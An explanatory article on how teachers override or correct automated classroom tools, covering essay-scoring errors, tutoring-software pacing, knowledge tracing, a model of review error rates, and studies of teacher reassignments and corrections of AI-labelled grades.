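# What teachers need to know and do to override or correct automated systems in the classroom

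## What does overriding a machine involve in a classroom?

Schools use software to pace lessons, mark written work, flag students who may be struggling and write teaching material. These programs make mistakes, and schools rely on teachers to fix them. An *override* is a teacher's decision to replace, reverse or ignore what a system has decided or recommended. In a *correction*, the teacher changes only part of the output, such as a grade or a sentence.

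In July 2025 a teacher at the Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that the scores a computer program had given students' essays on the state test, the MCAS, did not match the essays. The teacher told the principal and the district's leaders, and Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the assistant superintendent, reread the essays. Two scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a six. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a report on Boston.com, the state's testing contractor, Cognia, then traced the errors to a technical fault and had about 1,400 of 750,000 essays rescored.

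Massachusetts already had human scorers mark 10% of the essays as a check. If those essays were a representative sample, the scorers read about 140 of the wrongly scored ones. Yet the state education department says it learned of the fault during the weeks when districts can dispute preliminary results. The teacher in Lowell could not correct the scores directly. The complaint went through the principal, the district and the state department to the company, and was settled in early August.

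### Four kinds of output

Most classroom disagreements with software are more modest, and the means of acting on them differ with what the program produces.

*Pacing decisions* come from tutoring software, which sets exercises, gives hints and decides when a student moves on. Education Next (2025) describes products such as IXL, i-Ready, Zearn and DreamBox as smarter worksheets, with algorithms that predict which problems a learner needs next. IXL claims that 95 of the "top 100" school districts use it. Such programs usually keep a student on a skill until the estimated probability that the student knows it passes a set level, the *mastery threshold*. The teacher monitors students on a *dashboard*, which shows what the system has recorded or inferred about each one. LiveLab, the dashboard for Carnegie Learning's mathematics program MATHia, shows how active each student is and how many workspaces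 (short topic units) the student has finished, with a progress bar for the current one.

Accepting a pacing decision requires no action. A teacher who disagrees can restart or skip a problem, lock or unlock modules, or change a student's placement, according to Carnegie Learning's *The Class Details Page in Teacher's Toolkit (2024-2025)*. In the company's newer interface, restarting and skipping work only while the student is partway through a workspace, according to Carnegie Learning's *MATHia Assignment Tools in Clear Learning Center*. Moving a student on takes a few clicks, but Carnegie Learning's *How do I change a students placement in MATHia?* warns before the instructions that the move "will break the learning progression". Carnegie Learning's *Should I ever advance students in the MATHia software?* allows exceptions for students about to give up entirely, students who join mid-year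 and students in a difficult personal situation. All of this is a vendor's advice about its own product. Israni and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, found in the logs of a large algebra trial that teachers and students had not always kept to the intended order.

Steven Swanson, who teaches engineering, built a grading tool that drafts a numerical grade and a comment from a rubric, the list of criteria for the assignment. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes the four choices a teacher has for each piece of work: edit the draft, override it, reject it or return it to the student. An earlier version could also send out grades before Swanson had looked at them. Swanson removed that feature in April 2026, after a student mentioned being pleased with an encouraging comment that Swanson had never seen. The comment was accurate, but Swanson objected because the student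 had mistaken it for a teacher's judgement.

Commercial tools have other controls. Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword* lists them, drawing on product FAQs and teachers' forums, so it shows what vendors offer more than how well the controls work. In Gradescope, a teacher can change the rubric partway through grading and apply the change to every submission already marked, which corrects the marking rule rather than a single grade. CoGrader exports grades to Google Classroom only after the teacher clicks to approve them, but a teacher can do this without having read anything.

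State examinations give teachers much less scope to override the machine. In Texas a scoring engine marks every English-language essay first, and humans double-check about a quarter and take over the answers that the engine flags as "low confidence", as The Austin Chronicle explains. A school that disagrees with a score has to ask for a rescore. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that schools made 64,489 such requests for reading exams in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years before, and that human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores. Humans had given 42% of the scores that went up, so the total is not a count of machine errors. It also leaves out essays that were scored too high, because Texas does not let a rescore lower a mark, as News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* notes.

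*Warnings about a student* label the student as at risk of falling behind, likely to drop out or suspected of cheating. LiveLab, for example, has a setting that prioritises at-risk students on the teacher's screen. *Orchestrating Classrooms and Tutoring with Carnegie Learning's MATHia and LiveLab*, by Fancsali, Sandbothe and Ritter, who work for Carnegie Learning, presents such data as guidance on where human help should go. A warning changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so a teacher can reject it by carrying on as before or switching the setting off. The software may keep no record of that decision, which makes dismissed warnings hard to study.

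*Generated text* includes lesson plans, quizzes, reading passages and comments on student work. The teacher sees the entire output and can edit any part of it, discard it or replace it. Getting Smart found editing functions in Khanmigo, SchoolAI, Brisk and MagicSchool. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers et al., 2026) reports that teachers who edited feedback messages often shortened them substantially.

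A chatbot that talks directly to students is a harder case, because its replies reach the student before any teacher reads them. Teachers have to exercise much of their control beforehand, through the instructions and limits they set. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) argues that teachers need the authority to configure, adjust or override classroom chatbots, and tools for turning their professional judgement into settings.

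In ordinary lessons a teacher can usually also teach without the program, by setting a different exercise, marking by hand or asking the student what is wrong. How much control a teacher wants also varies by task. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) reports that teachers have preferred suggestions they can inspect and reject, and concludes that schools should decide how much to involve humans separately for each activity, instead of once for a whole system.

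### The steps of an override

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI in any field as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. The classroom version below follows that loop closely and adds the explanation a teacher owes the student.

1. **Notice that something may be wrong.** Gaube and colleagues point out that the evidence has to be available to the overseer, who must then spot it and read it correctly. In Lowell it was enough to see essay and score side by side. This step draws on knowledge of the students (a fluent writer with a zero is odd) and of the program's habits. Swanson's tool docked points now and then for work it had missed, and the usual culprits were cropped screenshots and faint handwriting. The students noticed, and came to say so. They will challenge the AI, Swanson writes,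 long before they challenge the teacher.

2. **Form an independent judgement.** The teacher reads the essay or works through the problem and reaches a view that does not lean on the program's answer. This takes knowledge of the subject and also *pedagogical content knowledge*: knowing how a particular subject is taught and how students typically misunderstand it. A mathematics teacher who recognises a common confusion about fractions can tell whether a wrong answer came from that confusion or from a slip of the keyboard.

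3. **Decide.** Having a different view is not yet a reason to act on it. Two competent people may differ by a point on a seven-point essay, while a gap of six points needs an explanation. The teacher has to weigh how often the program is right on work like this, how reliable the teacher's own judgement is, and what a mistake in either direction would do to the student.

4. **Act through the software.** This calls for practical knowledge of menus, and for permission to use them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes over from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In plainer words, the person must be able to change the outcome, know enough to judge it, be in command of their own conduct and want what the role requires. The Lowell teacher could judge the scores but had no power to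 change them.

5. **Explain the decision to the student.** When a student asks about a grade, Swanson writes, the answer cannot be "Because the system said so." In classrooms that tried automated grading, students questioned the scores, particularly where warm comments came with a low mark, and teachers stepped in to interpret, as *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports the same pattern, with teachers expected to validate, revise or clarify what the program had produced. The explanation draws on the rubric and on knowing the student, plus enough about the program to say what it missed.

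An override can fail at any step, even if the teacher gets the others right. A teacher who notices an error and judges it correctly, but cannot find the control to change the grade, leaves the student with the same wrong grade as if no one had checked it.

### Being in the loop, and trusting the right amount

Policy documents and sales material tend to cover all five steps with the phrase *human in the loop*, which means that a person reviews a system's output before or after it takes effect. For classrooms, ETS's *Human‑in‑the‑Loop* (2026), which promotes the testing company's own ethics course, uses the phrase to mean that educators stay responsible for interpreting the AI's output, weighing the context and making decisions they can defend. Laws on AI oversight have their own definitions, which affect who is responsible for a missed error.

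The phrase doesn't specify how much of the machine's work a person sees. A person reads every grade in Swanson's classes, about a quarter of essays in Texas and a tenth in Massachusetts. GovTech reports that New Jersey used to have both a machine and a human evaluate each piece of writing but has been moving away from that. The phrase also doesn't specify how carefully the person checks, if at all. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of mathematics problems that teachers personalised with generative AI, concludes that putting a teacher in the loop makes monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that research on oversight in general has had mixed results, and that training the overseers has helped only inconsistently.

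One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when correcting them took extra effort, and also when they already thought well of AI. A teacher with 120 comments to check will probably not use an override control that is three menus down.

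*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both tendencies by asking people to make an identification and then showing them an AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

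Those rates are far below the older figures for automated aids that *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites from Skitka and colleagues, in which people missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to catch and followed its wrong instructions nearly every time. Much seems to depend on who does the checking and whether they care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted the experiments it collected by participant. Several that found automation bias had used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. That is mildly encouraging for a teacher marking a familiar subject, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that expertise did not protect people from biases induced by a system's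 design.

A school would like its teachers to have *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy on the task at hand warrants. That accuracy can vary from task to task, so Swanson has good reason to rely on the tool for a clear scan and to double-check its output for a dim photograph.

### A simple model of review

Some arithmetic helps to show when a reviewing teacher makes things better. Let *e* be the machine error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the *catch rate*, the share of those errors that the teacher notices and puts right. A *false override* is an override of output that was right, and *f* is the share of right outputs that suffer one. Assume that every caught error ends up correct. The errors left after review are the ones the teacher missed plus the ones the teacher introduced:

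**final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f**

Automation bias lowers *c*, and algorithm aversion raises *f*.

Suppose a teacher or department has 2,000 essays to check, with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5%. Both rates are invented for this example. The discussion of evidence on grades covers measured behaviour, including that of teachers in a Greek grading experiment.

Suppose first that the program misgrades 20% of the essays, or 400. The teacher fixes 240 of them and misses 160. The teacher also wrongly changes 80 of the 1,600 correct grades. The 160 missed errors and 80 new ones make 240 wrong grades, or 12%, down from 20%.

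Now suppose the school buys a better program, with an error rate of 5%. It gets 100 essays wrong, of which the teacher fixes 60 and misses 40. The teacher also spoils 5% of the 1,900 grades that are now correct, which adds 95 errors. The total is 135 wrong grades, or 6.75%, so the same teacher, working exactly as before, has made the results worse than if nobody had checked.

Review reduces errors only when the teacher catches more errors than they add, that is, when *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*). For this teacher, the break-even point is a machine error rate of about 7.7%. The more accurate the program is, the lower the teacher's rate of false overrides must be for review to help. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, that rate would have to fall below 3.2% for a program with a 5% error rate, and below about 0.6% for a program with a 1% error rate.

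Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to work out whether the teacher could simply intervene less. It distinguishes a person's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell errors from correct output) from their *criterion* (how much evidence they want before acting). Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI in these terms, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to model checking tasks in tests of how well people work with AI.

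Suppose the teacher's ability to tell wrong grades from correct ones stays the same, but the teacher waits for stronger evidence before overriding, so that false overrides drop from 5% to 1%. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the catch rate also drops, from 60% to about 33%. With the 5% program, the final error rate is 4.3%, so review helps again, though two thirds of the machine's errors now get through. With the 20% program, the same caution raises the final error rate from 12% to 14.1%. How reluctant the teacher should be to override depends on how often the program fails, and a teacher who does not know that rate has no good way to decide. To catch most of the errors and also leave the correct grades alone, the teacher needs better sensitivity, which means knowing more about the subject, the students or how the program goes wrong.

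Among other simplifications, the model counts all errors equally, even though a false accusation of cheating does far more harm than a one-point mistake on homework. A school may reasonably accept more errors overall if fewer of them seriously harm students.

It also leaves out time. Texas officials estimate that scoring all essays by hand would require four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, Menchaca reports. The hours a teacher spends checking rarely appear in a budget, but they leave less time for other things. And *c* is unlikely to stay constant as *e* falls, because people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues note, and a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred has little to keep them alert.

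Finally, the formula treats each output separately, but real errors often share a cause. If a program misreads every essay on one question in the same way, no score stands out to a teacher who sees only the scores. A shared cause can also make catching one error far more valuable than the formula allows. The complaint from Lowell concerned three essays, and it helped bring about the rescoring of about 1,400 essays in 145 districts.

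## Do students gain when teachers overrule tutoring software?

A teacher who moves a student ahead in a mathematics program, or back for more practice, disagrees with the program's estimate of what the student knows. Whether the teacher's judgment is better depends on what the estimate leaves out and whether the teacher knows it.

### How the program arrives at its estimate

Many tutoring programs use *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) lists two mathematics tutors, MATHia and Lynnette, as examples. The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. The program cannot observe this directly, so it infers it from the student's answers. It allows for a *slip*, when a student who knows the skill gets a problem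 wrong, and a *guess*, when a student who does not know it gets one right.

The calculation needs four numbers. *L* is the probability that the student knows the skill, and its starting value is the *prior*. The slip rate is *s* and the guess rate is *g*. The *learning rate*, *t*, is the chance that a student who did not know the skill picks it up from one problem. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives a revised probability:

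**L after a correct answer = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]**

The numerator is the chance that the student knew the skill and answered correctly. The denominator adds the chance that the student did not know it and guessed. A wrong answer works the same way, with slips in place of correct work:

**L after a wrong answer = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]**

In both cases the program then adds something for what the student may have learned from the problem itself:

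**new L = revised L + (1 − revised L)t**

A program might start with a prior probability of 0.40 that a student knows a skill, and assume a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. If the student gets the first problem right, the probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75, and the learning step raises it to about 0.79. A second correct answer raises it to 0.94, and the learning step then raises it to 0.95. That is a common mastery threshold, so the program moves the student on after two problems.

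This student's true guess rate might be 0.50 if the questions offer two plausible options and the student is good at picking one. In that case, the same two correct answers should leave the estimate at only about 0.78.

| Correct answers in a row | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.20 | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.95 (student moves on) | 0.78 |
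| 3 | | 0.88 |
| 4 | | 0.94 |
| 5 | | 0.97 |

The guess rate has this much influence because it determines how strongly a correct answer counts as evidence. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by (1 − *s*)/*g*, which is 4.5 with a guess rate of 0.20 and only 1.8 with a guess rate of 0.50. The frequent guesser needs five correct answers in a row to justify the estimate that the program calculates after two.

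### What a teacher can add

Standard knowledge tracing uses one guess rate per skill for every student. A teacher may have better evidence about a particular answer, having watched the student eliminate options or copy from a neighbour, or seen them get the same kind of problem wrong on paper the day before. Some programs look for guessing. One common detector flags rapid answers and abuse of the hint button, but it will miss a student who ponders two options and then picks one.

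To use this knowledge well, the teacher has to understand that 0.95 is an estimate based on assumed rates, and that it can be badly off for a student who does not fit them. The teacher also has to know how much to correct it. At 0.78, the student still probably knows the skill. A teacher who assumes that a student who guesses doesn't know the skill, and sends the student back to the start of the topic, would be wrong more than three times in four, making what the error-rate model calls a false override.

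The sensible response is for the teacher to collect better evidence that the program can't get, for example by asking the student to explain a solution. Suppose, with invented rates, that a student without the skill would give a sound explanation only one time in 20, and a student with the skill would do so nine times in 10. A sound explanation then raises the estimated probability that the student has the skill from 0.78 to about 0.98, a bigger rise than three further correct answers on screen would produce. A muddled one lowers it to about 0.27, which makes a good case for holding the student back. The teacher doesn't need the algebra but does need to know that an answer is stronger evidence when it is hard to produce by luck, and needs pedagogical content knowledge to choose the question.

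Slips can have the opposite effect, making the program underestimate what a student knows. Suppose a student with the same starting values answers one problem correctly and the next one wrongly. The program's estimate falls to 0.42. If this student often mistypes answers and has a true slip rate of 0.30, the estimate should be 0.59. A teacher who can see correct working beside a wrong entry has a reason to let the student move on sooner than the program would.

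### Moving students on before mastery

The best historical evidence on how teachers use this power comes from a RAND Corporation trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, the forerunner of MATHia. RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven US states either to adopt the curriculum, which combined a textbook with the software, or to keep their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second year. In high schools assigned the curriculum, the second group scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the post-test than the comparison group. The first group scored slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

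Israni, Sales and Pane examined the software's logs for 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools that used it. A student's work on a section of the course could end in four ways: the student mastered it, ran out of problems and moved on without mastering it, or stopped using the software partway through, or a teacher *reassigned* the student to another section. Students mastered about 85% of the sections they worked on in the first year and 81% in the second. Teachers reassigned them out of about 1% in the first year and 2% in the second.

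Teachers departed from the principle of mastery learning when they skipped a student ahead, but the software did so about ten times as often. Over the two years, it moved students on from about 32,000 sections that they had finished without mastering, while teachers made about 3,100 reassignments.

Israni, Sales and Pane looked for three motives behind reassignment and found signs of each:

- Some teachers wanted a student to catch up. In Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, in about 40% of reassignments at least three quarters of the class had already mastered the section or run out of problems in it. The most common destination was simply the next unit.
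- Others wanted students to skip material that seemed too easy or less relevant. In Michigan in the second year, teachers took nearly everyone out of certain sections. In the first year, all 62 students whom teachers moved out of a unit on quadratic models and area went to the one on exponents.
- Others had an examination coming. Of the 1,082 reassignments in the first year, 991 fell between January and June, and in Texas in the second year it became much more common for teachers to move many classmates out of a section on the same day.

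The logs record each move but not the reason for it, so these motives are inferences from timing and from what classmates were doing. Much of the pressure seems to have come from above the teacher. Differences between schools accounted for 30% of the variation in reassignment in the first year and 43% in the second, and differences between states accounted for about another fifth. Lasting differences between individual students accounted for 3% and then 1%, so few teachers seem to have singled out particular students repeatedly, though these figures would not capture a teacher's reaction to one student's trouble with one section. Backward moves were rare, at 2% of reassignments in the first year and 8% in the second. The data contain hardly any cases of teachers holding a student back for more practice, which is the override that the guessing example calls for.

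### Did the overrides do harm?

Israni, Sales and Pane compared students who had been reassigned at least once with classmates who had not, adjusting for pre-test score, race, sex, grade, special education and gifted status, language background and eligibility for subsidised lunches. The reassigned students scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the post-test, with a 95% margin of error of 0.06. A drop that large would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile, and is nearly three quarters the size of the software's whole benefit in its good year.

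| Number of reassignments | Estimated effect on post-test (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| At least one | −0.15 ± 0.06 |
| One | −0.15 ± 0.07 |
| Two | −0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Three | −0.08 ± 0.15 |
| Four or more | −0.14 ± 0.17 |

The estimates do not show harm rising with the number of reassignments, a pattern one might expect if reassignment were harmful. However, few students had more than two reassignments, and the estimates in the later rows are too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

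Teachers did not choose at random which students to move, and they may have moved those who were already doing badly. Adjusting for pre-test scores accounts for only part of this, because students took the pre-test before the course began and fell behind during it. A teacher deciding in March has seen months of absences, missing homework and confusion that the adjustment leaves out. These problems could lower a student's post-test score whether or not the teacher overrode the software.

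Israni, Sales and Pane tested how much a hidden factor of this kind could matter. If it predicted both reassignment and post-test scores as well as the pre-test does, the margin around −0.15 would widen to 0.14, and the effect could be anywhere from −0.29 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero. If it predicted them about as well as the next-best predictors do, the margin would be 0.07. They conclude that confounding probably doesn't explain the whole relationship. That holds only if no hidden factor is stronger than the pre-test, and a teacher's day-to-day knowledge of who is failing algebra could well be a stronger predictor, at least of which students the teacher will reassign.

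The comparison is between students and their own classmates, so a class in which the teacher moved everyone adds almost nothing to the estimate. The result therefore applies mainly to moving some students while others stay, and it provides little evidence about reordering a course before an examination. It also does not isolate the effect of leaving a topic unmastered, because the classmates used for comparison had often left sections unmastered too, when the problems ran out.

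The estimated effects of reassignment varied between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18 around an average of −0.15. If they follow a bell curve, reassignment helped in about one classroom in five. Some teachers may have been much better than others at choosing whom to move, or may have sat down with the student afterwards to cover what was missing. These explanations can't be distinguished from the logs alone.

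A lagging student who is pushed forward to keep the class together will probably learn somewhat less, so a teacher should have a good reason to do it. The study can't support the broader claim that students learn less when teachers overrule tutoring software.

### The year the rules slipped

The same logs show that students followed the software's intended course much less closely in the second year, when the program worked, than in the first. The median student spent 24 hours on it, down from 33, and completed fewer problems. Reassignment doubled overall and in Texas rose from about 3% of sections to 14%. Schools in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky asked for customised versions that changed the order of the units, often to fit state standards or testing dates. If the software worked because students kept to its sequence, it should have worked better in the first year.

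These findings can be reconciled. Most departures from the standard order came from customised courses, which a school planned in advance, and a planned reordering is different from pulling one student out of a half-finished section. Teachers also had a year's experience by then. The total harm from reassignment, if real, was too small to decide the outcome. Even if teachers had moved half of the second-year students at least once, a loss of 0.15 for each would have lowered the average by only 0.075. Better use of the software elsewhere could easily have offset that loss.

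Other work on the trial gives further reason to doubt that strict mastery produced the software's benefits. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, found that students who were more likely to master their sections may have gained less from the software than students who were less likely to. Sales, Prihar and colleagues, in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, found that the program's effect varied from one test question to another. A school could have raised scores by steering its students towards the topics the software taught well, even if that broke the official order.

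### What dashboards show, and whether it helps

Teachers can't help a student who is guessing or stuck until they notice, which is hard in a room of 30 students working at their own pace. Most dashboards meant to help with this give prominence to the mastery estimate, but teachers want other information more. In *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019), five middle-school mathematics teachers named and ranked the superpowers they would like to have in class. All five wanted to see students' thought processes. "Knowing whether students really know something" ranked below most of the other common wishes, and some teachers said the mastery percentages in their existing reports gave them less to act on.

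The effect of viewing a report is easier to test than the effect of overriding the software, because researchers can randomly assign reminders to open the report. Lim, Heffernan and Sales did this in *Evaluating the Effects of Assignment Report Usage on Student Outcomes* (2025), with 330 teachers who were new to ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. Its reports show whether a student solved each problem at the first attempt without hints, solved it eventually with hints, or had to see the answer. After creating their first assignment, a random half of the teachers saw a pop-up urging them to open the report. Viewing it led more students to complete the next assignment, perhaps because the teacher seemed to be watching. It had no significant effect on how many students started that assignment or how well they did, after adjusting for expected performance. The estimates apply only to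 teachers whom a pop-up can persuade, and opening one report is a very small intervention.

An earlier experiment tried to separate the effect of watching from the effect of information. In 2018 Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, all at Carnegie Mellon University, tested Lumilo, a pair of mixed-reality glasses that lay live data from the tutoring software over the teacher's view of the room. The glasses could mark a student as idle (no activity for two minutes), struggling (three or more attempts at a skill without mastering it), misusing the software, or doing well. The trial covered 286 middle-school students in 18 classrooms with eight teachers, under three conditions:

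- the teacher ran the class as usual, without glasses;
- the teacher wore glasses that gave basic monitoring support;
- the teacher wore glasses that also showed the advanced analytics about learning and behaviour.

Students learned more with the full version than with either of the others, and the gap between students with stronger and weaker prior knowledge narrowed. Tes, a British education magazine, reported that the data seemed to lead teachers to spend more time with students of lower prior ability.

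Students were less likely to game the program when the teacher wore the basic glasses, even without the analytics. The Hechinger Report, a US education news site, compared this to employees who work harder when they think the boss is monitoring them. Holstein told the site that the basic glasses were included as a "sanity test", to avoid giving the analytics too much credit. The full version beat the basic one, so showing teachers where to go seems to have helped beyond the effect of students thinking they were being watched.

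This trial is the strongest evidence that students gain when a teacher steps in, though it concerns a mild form of override, in which the teacher decides that the program's hints are not enough for a student. It included only eight teachers, and it doesn't show which of their actions helped. A larger test may come from the successor, Lumilo 2. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant of almost $2 million from the US Education Department's research institute to develop and pilot it by June 2027.

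A more recent study of targeting, by Gurung and colleagues, followed 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one school, who used IXL alone in the autumn of 2024 and with hired remote tutors in the spring. Tutors approached students who had scored below the median for their grade and waited for the others to ask for help. Compared with the autumn, time on task rose by 25%, skill proficiency by 36% and growth on a standardised test by 61%. Every student had access to a tutor in the spring, so it is unclear how much of the rise would have happened without tutoring. Students near the median did about as well whether tutors approached them or waited to be asked. Those further below it seemed to benefit more from being approached, but the overall difference in test growth fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

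### Going back to the same students

Teachers tend to return to students they have already helped. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), a study led from North Carolina State University, analysed 1.4 million student actions in MATHia, from 339 students in 14 classes at ten US schools in 2022–23. Teachers in these classes could press a "Mark as Helped" button on the LiveLab dashboard after working with a student one to one. Students with no earlier help on record received it in 2.6% of their class sessions, compared with 6.8% for students the teacher had helped before. After adjustment for idle time, late starts, class size and fixed differences between students and between classes, earlier help still raised the odds of more help by about a third.

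That does not match what teachers say they try to do. The study began with interviews of nine middle-school mathematics teachers, who said they tried to divide their attention fairly and used recent visits to break ties between students. One said that a student who had already been helped twice should probably get one-to-one help later, outside the lesson.

Teachers may return to the same students out of favouritism, because they know something about them, or out of habit. A teacher who helped a student on Monday could remember them on Tuesday and go back, while a quieter student never comes to mind. The treatment of idle students fits the habit explanation. Idleness made a visit much more likely within the same session, but students who had been idle in one session were slightly less likely to get help in the next. Teachers seem to deal with idleness when they see it and then forget about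 it.

The case that teachers were acting on what they know about their students is at least as good. Some students need more help all year, and some ask for it more. The teacher knows who is still learning English, who has an individual education plan, and who will sit in front of a wrong answer for ten minutes rather than raise a hand. None of this is in LiveLab's logs. Jin and colleagues also found that students who had recently acquired new skills were less likely to get help in the following session, so teachers were moving away from students who were making progress. They count struggle among the states that matter to teachers, but the regression behind the "about a third" figure lists no term for it, so some of the stickiness may come from students who were still struggling.

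Teachers logged help in only 364 of 9,565 student sessions, even though the researchers had picked these classes because their teachers used the logging button relatively often. If teachers remember to press it mainly when helping students they already worry about, the log will show repeated visits to those students even where the teacher walked round the whole room.

An earlier analysis of nearly the same data suggests that teachers miss some struggling students. In *Who to Help?*, Jin, Borchers and colleagues divided lessons into 15-minute slices and looked at which students the teacher visited. Idle students had about three times the odds of receiving help. Struggling had no clear effect in either direction, though the margin of error was very wide. Yet struggling students had about two and a half times the odds of other students of asking the software for hints. A struggling student may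 look busy, which makes them harder to spot from across the room than an idle one. Teachers can therefore use a dashboard to correct their own impression of who needs help, as well as correcting the software's estimate of mastery.

It is hard to establish whether the repeated visits taught students anything. Help was weakly associated with acquiring new skills in the same session but did not predict new skills in the next. The study counted a skill as acquired when a statistical model put the student's chance of a correct answer above 80%. In that model, the chance rises by the same small amount with each practice opportunity for every student, and going from 70% to 80% takes about 59 opportunities. The measure would therefore miss a visit that improved a student's understanding without leading to more practice. Students may also have moved on to different content by the next session. Jin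 and colleagues say that the result does not show visits to be ineffective.

The repeated visits probably reflect teachers' knowledge of who needs help, along with some neglect of students who don't draw attention to themselves. The main reason to suspect neglect is the glasses trial, in which students learned more when live data changed where teachers went. The glasses would have helped little if unaided teachers had already been spending their time in the best way.

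Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards could list students who have gone without a visit, or set a soft cap on repeated visits. The list seems safer because it informs teachers and leaves the decision to them, while a cap would discourage repeated visits even when a student needs them, for example to have the question read aloud in Spanish. In NC State's announcement of the study, *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, Jin says that teachers "have their own definitions of fairness" and that software should help them act on those. A simple way to find out how well teachers know who needs help would be to ask them before a lesson which students will need it and why, then compare their answers with the software's predictions and the students' results on a later test.

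## Do teachers catch a machine's wrong grades?

Teachers' corrections of grades are easier to study than their decisions to overrule tutoring software, which are hard to prove right because nobody can directly observe what a student knows about a topic such as quadratics. To study grading, researchers can write a test answer that deserves a certain mark, attach a different mark to it and see what teachers do.

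### A wrong five out of ten

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher received a student's exercise from their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating which of the five answers were correct. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI grading system had. The quality of the work also varied at random. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the 5 was three points below the fair mark of 8. Others saw one correct answer, so the 5 was three points above the fair mark of 2. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

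Three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist wrote the scenarios, and no AI had graded the work. The researchers used ChatGPT-4o to check that AI graders make similar mistakes. The work and the proposed mark were the same under both labels, so any difference in the teachers' responses beyond chance must come from the label.

The main measure was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and a teacher who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

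| Error in the proposed mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. Without adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or 14%. The change between these two estimates is within the margin of error, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

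For marks that were too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not show that teachers treat the two kinds of error differently. However, in a combined analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between the two groups, which supports that conclusion.

More worryingly, much of the error remained under either label. When a harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, the average gap was still 46% of the original three points, compared with 53% under the AI label. For lenient marks, it was 64% with the colleague label and 60% with the AI label. The task was easy, since the list showed which answers were correct and the teacher only had to count them. A school that hid the source of its AI grades might remove 0.3 points of error in the harsh case, but nearly 1.4 points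 would remain.

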